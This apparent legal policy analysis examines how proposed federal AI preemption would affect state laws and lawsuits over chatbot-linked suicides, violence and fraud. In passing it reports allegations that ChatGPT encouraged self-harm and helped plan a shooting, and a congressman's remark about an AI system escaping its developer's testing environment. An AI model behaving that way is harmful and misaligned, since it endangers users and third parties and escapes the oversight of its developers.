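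Illinois's HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act effective January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or to use zip codes as a proxy for those groups. Employers must also notify workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion.

Most of the ban should survive. If Illinois already forbids a manager's hiring practice because of its discriminatory effects, forbidding the same practice with software does not burden lawful activity. An employer would have a better case against any part of the ban that holds software to a stricter standard than managers. The notice requirement has no counterpart for human decisions, so Illinois would have to argue that the burden it imposes is small.

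California's rules on automated decisions cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's replacement law takes effect. They must notify people before using the technology for a significant decision, explain its role on request and, in some cases, let people opt out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law, so they don't reach many automated systems. They also apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's law can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

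Consumer Finance Monitor grouped California's rules with Colorado's 2024 act as laws that a broad ban on regulating AI development could make unenforceable. The ban would have to be very broad to cover California's rules, because they mainly govern how businesses use technology on their customers and workers. A company would do better to argue that the rules unduly burden its use of AI. It would object most to the opt-out, which can require it to maintain a separate human process for anyone who asks. California could answer that its exceptions limit this burden, since some businesses can let people appeal to a human reviewer instead of offering an opt-out.

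### Therapy and other licensed work

Laws that keep AI out of a profession impose a heavier burden than laws that require an audit or a notice. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

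Whether the principle protects AI therapy depends on whether the chatbot is compared to a licensed or an unlicensed therapist. A company would argue that therapy is lawful without AI, so Illinois is burdening a lawful activity about as heavily as it can. Illinois would argue that only licensed people may provide therapy, and a chatbot has no license. The state has the better argument, because without AI the company could not legally hire unlicensed staff to treat the same clients.

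On this view, many rules about licensed work would survive. Oregon bars AI systems from using the title of nurse, which an untrained person may not use either. California lets a health insurer refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or other qualified professional makes the decision. An insurer could not leave that decision to an unlicensed clerk, so a ban on leaving it to software does not prohibit anything that was lawful before. Pennsylvania's suit over chatbots that claimed to be psychiatrists is even safer from preemption, because it relies on a licensing law that applies to everyone.

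A chatbot that only comforts people is different, because unlicensed people can lawfully offer some emotional help. Illinois exempts peer support and religious counseling from its therapy law. If the state treated similar help from a chatbot as therapy, the chatbot's operator could argue that Illinois was restricting AI for something any volunteer may do. The state would then have to rely on the evidence of dependence and manipulation, and show why a warning or a crisis protocol would not be enough.

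The ban is hardest to defend as it applies to licensed therapists. A therapist may guide a client through breathing exercises in person, but may not have an AI system lead a therapeutic conversation about the same exercises between appointments, even after checking everything the system is likely to say. Illinois would have to explain why it forbids this outright when it could make the therapist responsible for supervising the system.

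## Penalizing developers for what others do

Under the framework's last prohibition, states could punish someone who used AI to commit a crime but could not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." DLA Piper read this as favoring developers who worry about downstream liability. The firm could not tell how a national standard would put the prohibition into effect, and thought Congress might fight over the wording.

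### The wording

Penalizing someone ordinarily means punishing them. Fines and prison sentences are penalties, and punitive damages probably are too. Ordinary damages are meant to compensate the victim, so on a strict reading a suit to recover stolen savings does not penalize anyone. Law firms mostly ignored this distinction. Freshfields paraphrased "penalize" as "imposing liability", and Nelson Mullins wrote that states could not "hold developers liable" for misuse.

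Part I of the framework gives the broad reading some support. There the White House warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could cause "excessive litigation," which is mainly a complaint about private lawsuits. But the drafters used the word "liability" in Part I and chose a different one in Part VII.

The prohibition should not cover most suits over a user's self-harm. When a family sues over a user's suicide, the user is the person the product allegedly harmed, not a third party, and almost no state treats suicide as a crime. By contrast, a user who defrauds a stranger is clearly a third party who has acted unlawfully.

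"Unlawful" is broader than "criminal" because it includes violations of civil law, such as a landlord using a model to reject families with children. The term can also produce strange results. If a chatbot wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible and a user innocently serves it to guests, the guests could sue the developer. But if the user asked the chatbot for a poisonous mushroom and served it on purpose, the developer might be immune.

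The prohibition protects only "AI developers". If a start-up ran a chatbot on a model it bought from OpenAI, and a user of the chatbot committed a crime, the state could perhaps hold the start-up liable but not OpenAI. OpenAI also runs its own chatbot, ChatGPT, and a state could argue that it acts as an operator, not a developer, when it decides whether to suspend a ChatGPT account.

The most important word in the prohibition may be "for." In a negligence suit, the plaintiff accuses the developer of its own carelessness, such as releasing a model without safeguards. Liability for someone else's conduct is, strictly, vicarious liability, as when an employer pays for a crash caused by its driver. If the White House meant only vicarious liability, the prohibition would have very little effect, because states hardly ever hold manufacturers vicariously liable for the crimes of strangers. According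 to Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, the main difficulty is that a chatbot's output depends on both its design and what the user types, so it is often unclear which of the two caused a harm.

### One fraud under both clauses

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write messages in a bank's name, and a retired teacher sends him $40,000. He lives abroad and she cannot find him, so she sues the developer for negligence. She argues that its model should have refused, or that the company should have noticed one account writing thousands of messages in the same bank's name.

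Her suit seems to fit both the exception for general laws and the prohibition, because she relies on ordinary negligence law and a third party committed the fraud.

If Congress used "penalize" in its narrow sense, the two clauses would not conflict here. The teacher could recover her $40,000 but not punitive damages, and the attorney general could not fine the developer for the fraud. If "penalize" covered all liability, the outcome would depend on what the suit was "for". The developer would argue that the teacher lost her money to a fraud and wants someone else to pay for it, while she would argue that she is suing over the missing safeguards.

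If the court sided with the developer on both points, it would still have to decide which clause prevails. Courts often let a specific provision override a general one, and the prohibition is more specific than an exception for every general law. But courts also prefer a reading that gives both clauses some effect. The teacher would win under one such reading, which would leave ordinary negligence law in place and bar only statutes that create special liability for AI developers.

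Just Security has the same conflict. It expects ordinary negligence and product liability law to survive, but it also expects the prohibition to override an old principle of ordinary product liability law, that manufacturers are liable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely.

Different facts could change the result. If the developer had advertised that its model could not impersonate banks, the teacher could sue over that false statement, much as Texas acted over Pieces's accuracy claims. If an AI agent had invented the scheme and contacted her without anyone's instructions, there would be no third party to blame. *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House paid little attention to AI that acts without human authority.

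### The suits over suicide

Chatbot makers already face many such suits, and their main defenses do not depend on preemption. One defense is that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and so is not subject to strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, and predicts that the negligence claims will depend on whether the chatbot caused the harm.

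A federal judge in Florida considered these defenses in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let several others proceed, including one for wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that Character.AI may count as a product. Conway also found that the company owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk.

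The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway replied that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She decided only that the claims could go forward, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a jury or an appeals court considered them. Tran therefore overstates the outcome by describing the case as cleanly resolved as a design defect.

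Most of the suits against OpenAI over suicides are in California. In February, an order in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined suits from several counties. The suits concern GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion are over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The parents of the youngest, Adam Raine, claim defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

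More suits followed in the autumn. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had planned how she should reduce the medicine keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

### The suits over violence

Other plaintiffs say a chatbot helped or encouraged someone to hurt another person. In Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT turned him against her over months of conversations and stresses that she never used it (Fortune (2025)).

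Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court. In April 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss that case in favor of the mother's case in state court, according to Courthouse News. He decided only that the federal case did not have to wait, and did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable. The law firm Hagens Berman nevertheless presents the decision as a denied motion to dismiss.

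OpenAI argued more directly about duty when it asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company, which denies wrongdoing, said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Prosecutors say ChatGPT told the accused gunman which place and time would offer the most potential victims, Fortune (2026) reported. The widow of one of the two people killed says OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone to such a plan (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

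That argument is harder to make about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's account eight months earlier, and the province alleges that company leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). In September, OpenAI asked a California court to dismiss the victims' suits, partly because it thinks they should be heard in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

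In a third case, a woman says she herself told OpenAI that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but then did nothing (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). OpenAI says it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation. In April, a San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked for now, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

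States have sued too. In June, Florida accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters and of marketing ChatGPT as safe (NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). A federal judge later sent the case back to state court.

### Which suits would survive

If "penalize" covered all liability and the prohibition overrode the exception for general laws, the suits would divide roughly like this:

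| Suit | Whose conduct caused the harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Raine and other suicide cases | The user, who harmed himself | Survives |
| Epilepsy death | The user, who followed medical advice | Survives |
| Soelberg's estate, over his own death | The user, who harmed himself | Probably survives |
| Adams's estate | A user who killed someone else | Barred |
| Florida State and Tumbler Ridge | A user who killed other people | Barred |
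| Stalking victim | A user who harassed someone else | Damages barred; order to block the account probably survives |
| Florida's state suit | Gunmen, and OpenAI's own marketing | Aiding and abetting claim barred; marketing claim survives |

If "penalize" included compensation, the Greenwich cases would have an odd result, because Soelberg's estate could seek damages for his suicide but the estate of the woman he killed could not seek them for her death. If "penalize" covered only punishment, both estates could seek compensation, and Florida's demand for penalties over the shootings would be the claim most vulnerable to preemption.

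The framework might preempt some claims even in the suicide cases. A jury that finds a chatbot defectively designed is in effect telling the company to build it differently, and OpenAI could argue that this is state regulation of AI development. Just Security reads the ban on regulating development as protecting companies from liability for their design choices. Failure-to-warn claims would be easier to defend against preemption, because a company can add a warning without changing the model.

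### Two earlier federal shields

Cooper and colleagues compare the prohibition to two existing federal statutes that protect companies from liability for what others do, both of which are much more precise.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites and other online services from liability for what their users post. Courts may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", and "no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. That wording clearly covers private suits for damages. The statute's exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

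A service also loses Section 230's protection for content it helped create, because anyone responsible for content even "in part" counts as a provider of it. This could be a serious problem for a company whose model writes the text. Tran found in April 2026 that no AI company had seriously tested Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text, and suspects that companies would rather win on other grounds than risk an unfavorable ruling. The White House's prohibition has no exception for developers that helped create the content, so a developer could keep its immunity no matter how much its model contributed to the crime.

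The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, passed in 2005, bars suits against gun makers and sellers over the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun "by the person or a third party". The barred remedies include damages, injunctions, fines and penalties. Congress thus specified that the shield covers compensation and misuse by the plaintiff, two points that the White House left open.

The firearms act also has exceptions. Victims can still sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller should know is likely to misuse it. They can sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. They can also sue over a defective design, unless someone deliberately fired the gun in committing a crime.

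A similar act for AI would treat the pending cases differently from the White House's version. The woman in the stalking case has already claimed negligent entrustment, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could try the same theory because OpenAI had suspended the shooter. A design-defect claim over the Florida State shooting would probably fail because the shooting was a deliberate crime.

### Who should pay

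One argument for the prohibition is that honest and dishonest people can use a general-purpose model for much the same tasks. For example, a bank and a fraudster could both use it to write a polite message asking a customer to confirm a payment. If developers had to pay for every fraud, they might refuse many honest requests or stop offering the tool. A start-up that releases an open model could not withdraw it after learning of the misuse. Tran also cites a well-established principle that companies are not liable for what third parties do with their lawfully marketed products.

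To comply with a duty to warn, a company would have to monitor private conversations for signs of planned violence, and it might report people who were writing a crime novel or venting about a boss.

The case against the prohibition is that the wrongdoer often can't pay or can't be found, while the developer can often prevent the harm most cheaply. In the bank example, the developer could look for accounts that send thousands of similar messages, while the teacher sees only one message, which looks real. If developers never had to pay for such losses, they would have less reason to look. Negligence law already protects a careful developer, because a plaintiff has to prove the developer failed to take reasonable care. That weakens the complaint about open-ended liability, though even a developer that wins has to pay its lawyers.

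In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and Bullock (2025) warned a California working group that limiting tort liability is a "risky bet" while nobody knows how large AI's risks are or which safeguards work. Lior (2026) goes further in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, proposing that AI companies have a duty to protect or warn. The title refers to a 1976 California case which held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten.

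The argument for immunity is strong when misuse looks like ordinary work and the developer had no warning, but weak when someone has told the company that a particular user is dangerous. Congress could therefore deny immunity to a developer that knew of a specific threat and took no reasonable steps to address it.

### State liability bills

Some states have tried to settle these questions themselves. Missouri considered a comprehensive AI liability bill in 2026. Congress had not preempted any state AI laws, but according to MultiState, the bill met resistance because the state might have lost $900 million in federal broadband money.

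California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, is narrower. It bars a company that developed, modified or used AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was to blame. The third-party prohibition would probably not preempt this law, because AB 316 concerns what the AI did and doesn't hold anyone responsible for a user's crime.

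A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, S 358, would have made developers of some models strictly liable for certain injuries to nonusers. The framework's prohibition would not apply if an AI agent injured someone without any user breaking the law. But because the bill singled out AI developers, the state could not rely on the exception for general laws, and a court might consider the bill a regulation of AI development.

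Tran expects a federal shield to affect state legislatures before it affects the courts, because legislators would have to guess whether a safety duty might count as liability for users' conduct. She thinks a specific duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a crisis protocol, would probably survive, but a broad duty to keep monitoring users and adjusting safeguards would be more vulnerable. Legislators might therefore write clearer laws, or they might avoid requiring developers to act when a user appears dangerous, which is the duty that matters most in cases like Tumbler Ridge.

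## How bills in Congress redrew the line

The two main House texts that followed the framework define preemption by subject, and their preemption clauses don't mention "undue burden." They keep the framework's prohibition on regulating AI development but omit its prohibitions on burdening lawful uses of AI and on penalizing developers for what other people do. Between June and July 2026, the sponsors narrowed the remaining prohibition from all AI development to three subjects.

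### Blackburn's draft and the June offer

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act came out in March 2026, the same month as the framework. It sets preemption title by title instead of in one general clause, so whether a state law is preempted depends on which title covers its subject. One title could override state laws on digital replicas, for example, while another preserved state laws on children. A state act that covers many subjects, as Texas's TRAIGA does, might have to satisfy the preemption rules of several titles.

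In June the White House also offered to pair preemption with bills on child safety and digital replicas, two subjects that had caused trouble for the 2025 moratorium. The House passed a child-safety package at the end of that month, but by early December Congress had not enacted preemption in exchange. The bill that House members introduced in July would leave state laws on both subjects in force, which gave the states less reason to want the trade.

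### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued in a joint op-ed that a policy on such a transformative technology would last only if both parties wrote it. Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 moratorium, conceded federal duties for frontier developers, and Trahan conceded broad preemption.

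For three years, the draft would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (quoted in Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The White House had left "development" undefined. The draft defines it as what a developer does or directs before deploying a model, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

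The exceptions are broad. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists laws of general applicability, common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds examples, including product liability claims and laws on civil rights, labor, copyright and consumer privacy. The retired teacher who lost $40,000 to a fraudster could therefore still sue the model's developer for negligence. Under the framework, her suit might have failed because it sought to hold a developer liable for someone else's crime.

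Trahan's office divides the affected state laws into two groups. It would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law on frontier models that also requires outside audits. Frontier developers would have similar duties under a federal statute, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. It would simply preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and the watermarking rule in the state's AI Transparency Act. The office objected that AB 2013 applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. It proposed voluntary federal standards to replace the watermarking rule.

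Even with the sponsors' list, commentators disagreed about which state laws the draft would preempt. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would not override the Illinois law, while DLA Piper thought it could preempt all three frontier laws. The word "federalize" may have caused some of the confusion, since it suggests that the state laws would remain in force. The draft would make their requirements federal, but the states could no longer enforce their own versions.

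Bullock expects the draft to preempt much more than Trahan's list. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he compares it with phrases that courts have already interpreted. He reads it as narrower than the airline statute's "relating to", but broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal law on spam email, which displaces only state laws that name the subject on their face. He thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when California tried to control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. A law that a company could realistically obey only by changing how it trains a model would then be preempted, even if the text mentioned only deployment.

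On that test, Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly preempt AB 2013, TRAIGA, Colorado's replacement law and some of California's rules on automated decisions. His conclusion is well supported for AB 2013 and for TRAIGA's bans on developing certain systems, but too sweeping for Colorado. Most of Colorado's law regulates banks, employers and other deployers when they use software to make decisions about people, and the draft protects laws on use. Only the requirement that developers describe their training data to customers is at real risk of preemption.

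Bullock is less sure about chatbot laws, because a single state statute could regulate both deployment and development. A company can remind users every three hours that a chatbot is not human by adding a timer to its app, but it may have to train the model differently to stop it from flattering teenagers. The definition also does not settle what happens when a company retrains a model it has already released. The company might say that the retrained version is a new model it has not yet deployed, while the state would say that the retraining corrects a product already on the market.

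The draft's preemption would expire after three years, which Trahan's office says would force Congress to return to the subject. The federal duties would continue, so if Congress did nothing, states could start adding stricter rules on top of them. Bullock is more worried about the years before it expires. He expects states to respond to more capable models with laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and the draft would block those laws until about 2029.

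### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, known as the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause is in Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A state or local government could not adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in one of three subject areas:

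- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks; and
- developers' reports to government about safety incidents.

The bill then lists four things that states could still do:

- enforce generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- regulate how deployers and users employ AI, including through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws, as long as they put no substantive duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models;
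- pass laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms caused by the use of AI; and
- govern their own purchase and use of AI.

The bill's exception for minors plainly includes statutes written for AI, which settles the doubt about whether the framework's "particular laws to protect children" covers them. The bill's examples include age verification, parental controls and rules on content that promotes self-harm. New York could keep its ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors without having to show that the ban applied generally or imposed only a light burden.

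| Framework's term | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Undue burden | Dropped | Dropped |
| No state regulation of AI development | Kept, with a definition and a three-year limit | Narrowed to three subjects, with no time limit |
| No undue burden on uses that are lawful without AI | Dropped; laws on use survive | Dropped; laws on use survive |
| No penalties for third parties' conduct | Dropped; common law claims survive | Dropped; general laws survive |
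| Laws of general applicability | Kept | Kept, if they do not target AI developers |
| Child-protection laws | No separate exception | Kept, including AI-specific laws |
| Zoning | No separate exception, and little need for one | No separate exception, and little need for one |
| A state's own use of AI | Kept as regulation of use | Kept expressly |

One problem with the new clause is that the bill does not define the word "new". If it means "passed after this act", SB 53 would survive, because California enacted it in 2025. But the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is meant to displace. The bill also forbids states to "enforce" such requirements, not just to adopt them, which suggests that it covers laws already passed.

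"New" could instead mean "beyond what federal law requires". That reading fits the rest of the sentence better, but it would leave California with more power than the sponsors seem to want. A duty in SB 53 that matched one in the federal act would not be new, so California could keep enforcing it with its own penalties. Developers could then face both state and federal fines for breaking the same rule. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new" or by naming the three state laws in the bill.

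The list of subjects also leaves gaps. SB 53's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks would probably survive, because it is not a disclosure by a developer, an audit or an incident report. A state might also argue that it could still fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan, since following a plan is different from publishing one. And although the bill would stop New York from requiring an extra report on a model's risks, it does not clearly cover a state law that forbids the release of a dangerous model, like the ban New York dropped from the original RAISE Act.

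A developer would have other arguments against such a ban. The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a court might find that a separate state ban obstructed the federal plan. The bill's exceptions do not rule this out, because they provide only that nothing in "this section" limits the states. Other sections could still displace state law by implication, as the airbag rules did in *Geier*. A developer would also quote Trahan's office, which describes the preemption as matching the functions that the act "occupies", a word that courts associate with field preemption.

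Section 9 also creates a gap in timing, because it has no delayed start and states would lose their power when the president signed the bill. Large developers would have at least a year to publish the safety plan that the federal act requires. In the meantime, California could no longer make them publish one, unless the word "new" saved its law.

The federal duties would also apply to a different set of companies. SB 53's test is $500 million in annual revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's is more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion would escape most of SB 53 but not the federal rules. An established company that earned $600 million a year and had spent $900 million on AI over three years would meet SB 53's test but not the federal one, so it would lose state duties that federal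 law would not fully replace.

In other respects, the bill is stricter than the state laws. It requires an annual outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to let a licensed organization assess whether their safeguards are adequate. And unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

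### Four state measures under each text

The table shows the effect of these changes on California's SB 53, Colorado's replacement law on automated decisions, California's SB 243 on companion chatbots, and a deception suit like the one Texas brought against Pieces over its accuracy claims.

| State measure | Framework as written | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly preempted, with no federal replacement | Mostly preempted for three years, with similar federal duties | Disclosure and reporting duties probably preempted; whistleblower protections probably survive |
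| Colorado's replacement law | Developers' duties exposed; deployers' duties depend on "undue" | Developers' duties exposed; deployers' duties survive | Survives |
| SB 243 | Disputed | Mostly survives; any rule that requires retraining is exposed | Survives, with a small doubt about annual reports |
| Deception suit | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Colorado's law benefits most from the change of wording. Under the framework, the state would have to defend both the law's burden and its duties on developers, while under the FRONTIER Act it would have to defend neither. The law requires developers to disclose the limits of tools used for lending and hiring, and a biased hiring tool is not a catastrophic risk under the Act's definition, which is close to SB 53's.

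The doubt about SB 243 comes from careless drafting in Section 9. Two of the section's three subject areas are limited to catastrophic risks, but the third, on incident reports, covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". An operator that builds its own model might argue that SB 243's annual reports on crisis referrals are incident reports. The exception for minors would not fully answer that argument, because SB 243 also protects adults. A court would probably still reject the argument, because the heading refers to frontier AI and the bill's examples are events such as stolen model weights and catastrophic harm.

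Even under the FRONTIER Act, California's suit against OpenAI over its testing of unreleased models is a much harder case than a deception suit. The state relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, which do not target AI developers, so the exception for general laws should protect the claims, but it may not protect the remedy. If a judge ordered OpenAI to hire an outside monitor for its tests, the company could argue that this was an "order" imposing a new auditing duty, and that an order against one AI developer targets AI developers. California would reply that Congress meant orders issued by governors and agencies, not court judgments. California's reading is more natural, but the bill does not state it explicitly.

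### Supporters and opponents

The White House was unenthusiastic about the June draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the administration as skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, which is consistent with its framework, which proposed no duties for frontier developers. But Bullock thinks the administration's view of the risks was changing. In April, Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, with cyber abilities that alarmed officials. In June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock concludes from this episode that Congress should write a proper procedure before the next emergency.

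The FRONTIER Act contains such a procedure, and the White House may not like it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days, but would have to give reasons that a court could review. The bill would bar all other federal officials, expressly including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration would get one national standard but would have less freedom to act alone.

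Many Democrats thought the June draft did too little. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. Bullock found this somewhat unfair because he considered the draft's federal duties the best anyone had proposed. He still opposed it because he thought the preemption was too broad. The draft would have displaced state laws on many subjects in exchange for federal rules on one, and it offered nothing on child safety.

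Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, which is a good argument against the December executive order and the FTC's proposed statement but not against an act of Congress.

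Bullock had suggested a compromise in which Congress would preempt state laws only on subjects where it set its own rules. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that. In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that he had supported the first draft to get a better bill, and that advice from researchers and civil society groups had produced one. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the public should hear about an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but urgent.

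State attorneys general and state legislators have different interests in these bills. Attorneys general could choose to receive developers' audit reports and could sue under the federal act for up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. An attorney general in a state with no frontier law would gain a power that the legislature had never granted. Legislators would only lose power, because they could no longer write their own rules on these subjects. The Associated Press found in June that some legislators did not want to stop writing them.

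Companies did not agree either. Anthropic wanted any preemption interpreted narrowly, while trade groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA had spent a year arguing for a single national standard. Yet the Washington Examiner counted industry groups among the June draft's opponents, along with civil society and labor. One likely reason is that the draft would do little for most of the businesses that complained about fifty sets of rules. McGuireWoods told companies that merely use AI that the draft's requirements would not apply to them. Much of its relief from state laws would not apply to them either, so a national employer would still have to follow Colorado's rules on automated decisions and Illinois's rules on hiring.

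The narrower FRONTIER Act would do almost nothing for start-ups with no lawyer, whose troubles make the best case for preemption. It would displace three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, that most of those start-ups never had to obey. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for covering only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and those companies can afford lawyers in all three states.

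Some Democrats wanted to move in the opposite direction from the framework, in which the White House had asked Congress to shield developers from some lawsuits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat had drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced her own plan to address catastrophic AI risks.

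### After the midterms

None of these texts had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, with no further action listed by early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that 11 other AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

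Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after the November midterms. Republicans could not get preemption through Congress when they controlled it, and they will now need Democratic leaders even to schedule a vote. Democrats, in turn, will need a bill that President Trump does not veto as too hard on AI companies. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and the election made that clearer.

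It also changed what a compromise might contain. In a section-by-section summary published on 19 November, Trahan called for floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal rule. Four months earlier, she had sponsored a bill that would have stopped states from adding to federal duties on frontier risk. A floor would answer Carson's objection and let SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law remain in force wherever they are stricter. But it would abandon most of what the White House asked for, because a "minimally burdensome national standard" would not be national, or reliably minimal, if every state could exceed it.

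### Who decides that a state law is more protective

A federal floor requires some way to compare state laws with the federal rule. The comparison is easy if only the deadlines differ. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft would have done, New York's 72-hour deadline would be more protective. But New York counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If the federal act combined the June draft's deadline with the FRONTIER Act's broader definition, New York's law would require faster reports about fewer incidents, and a court could not easily say which law was more protective overall.

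The court could avoid that problem by comparing one provision at a time. A developer would then follow New York's deadline for the incidents that New York covers and the federal deadline for the rest. The public would get the stronger protections of both laws, but companies would have to follow the strictest state rule on every point, which is the outcome that supporters of preemption fear most.

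Some rules protect some people but put others at risk. California's Adam's Law requires an operator to alert parents when a chatbot detects that a child may harm himself. That protects most children, but a teenager who is afraid of a violent father may be safer if the chatbot refers him to a crisis line without alerting his parents. If a federal act required only the referral, California would call its own rule more protective, and a privacy group might disagree. Age checks raise the same problem, because requiring an identity document keeps more children out but also means collecting more sensitive data about everyone.

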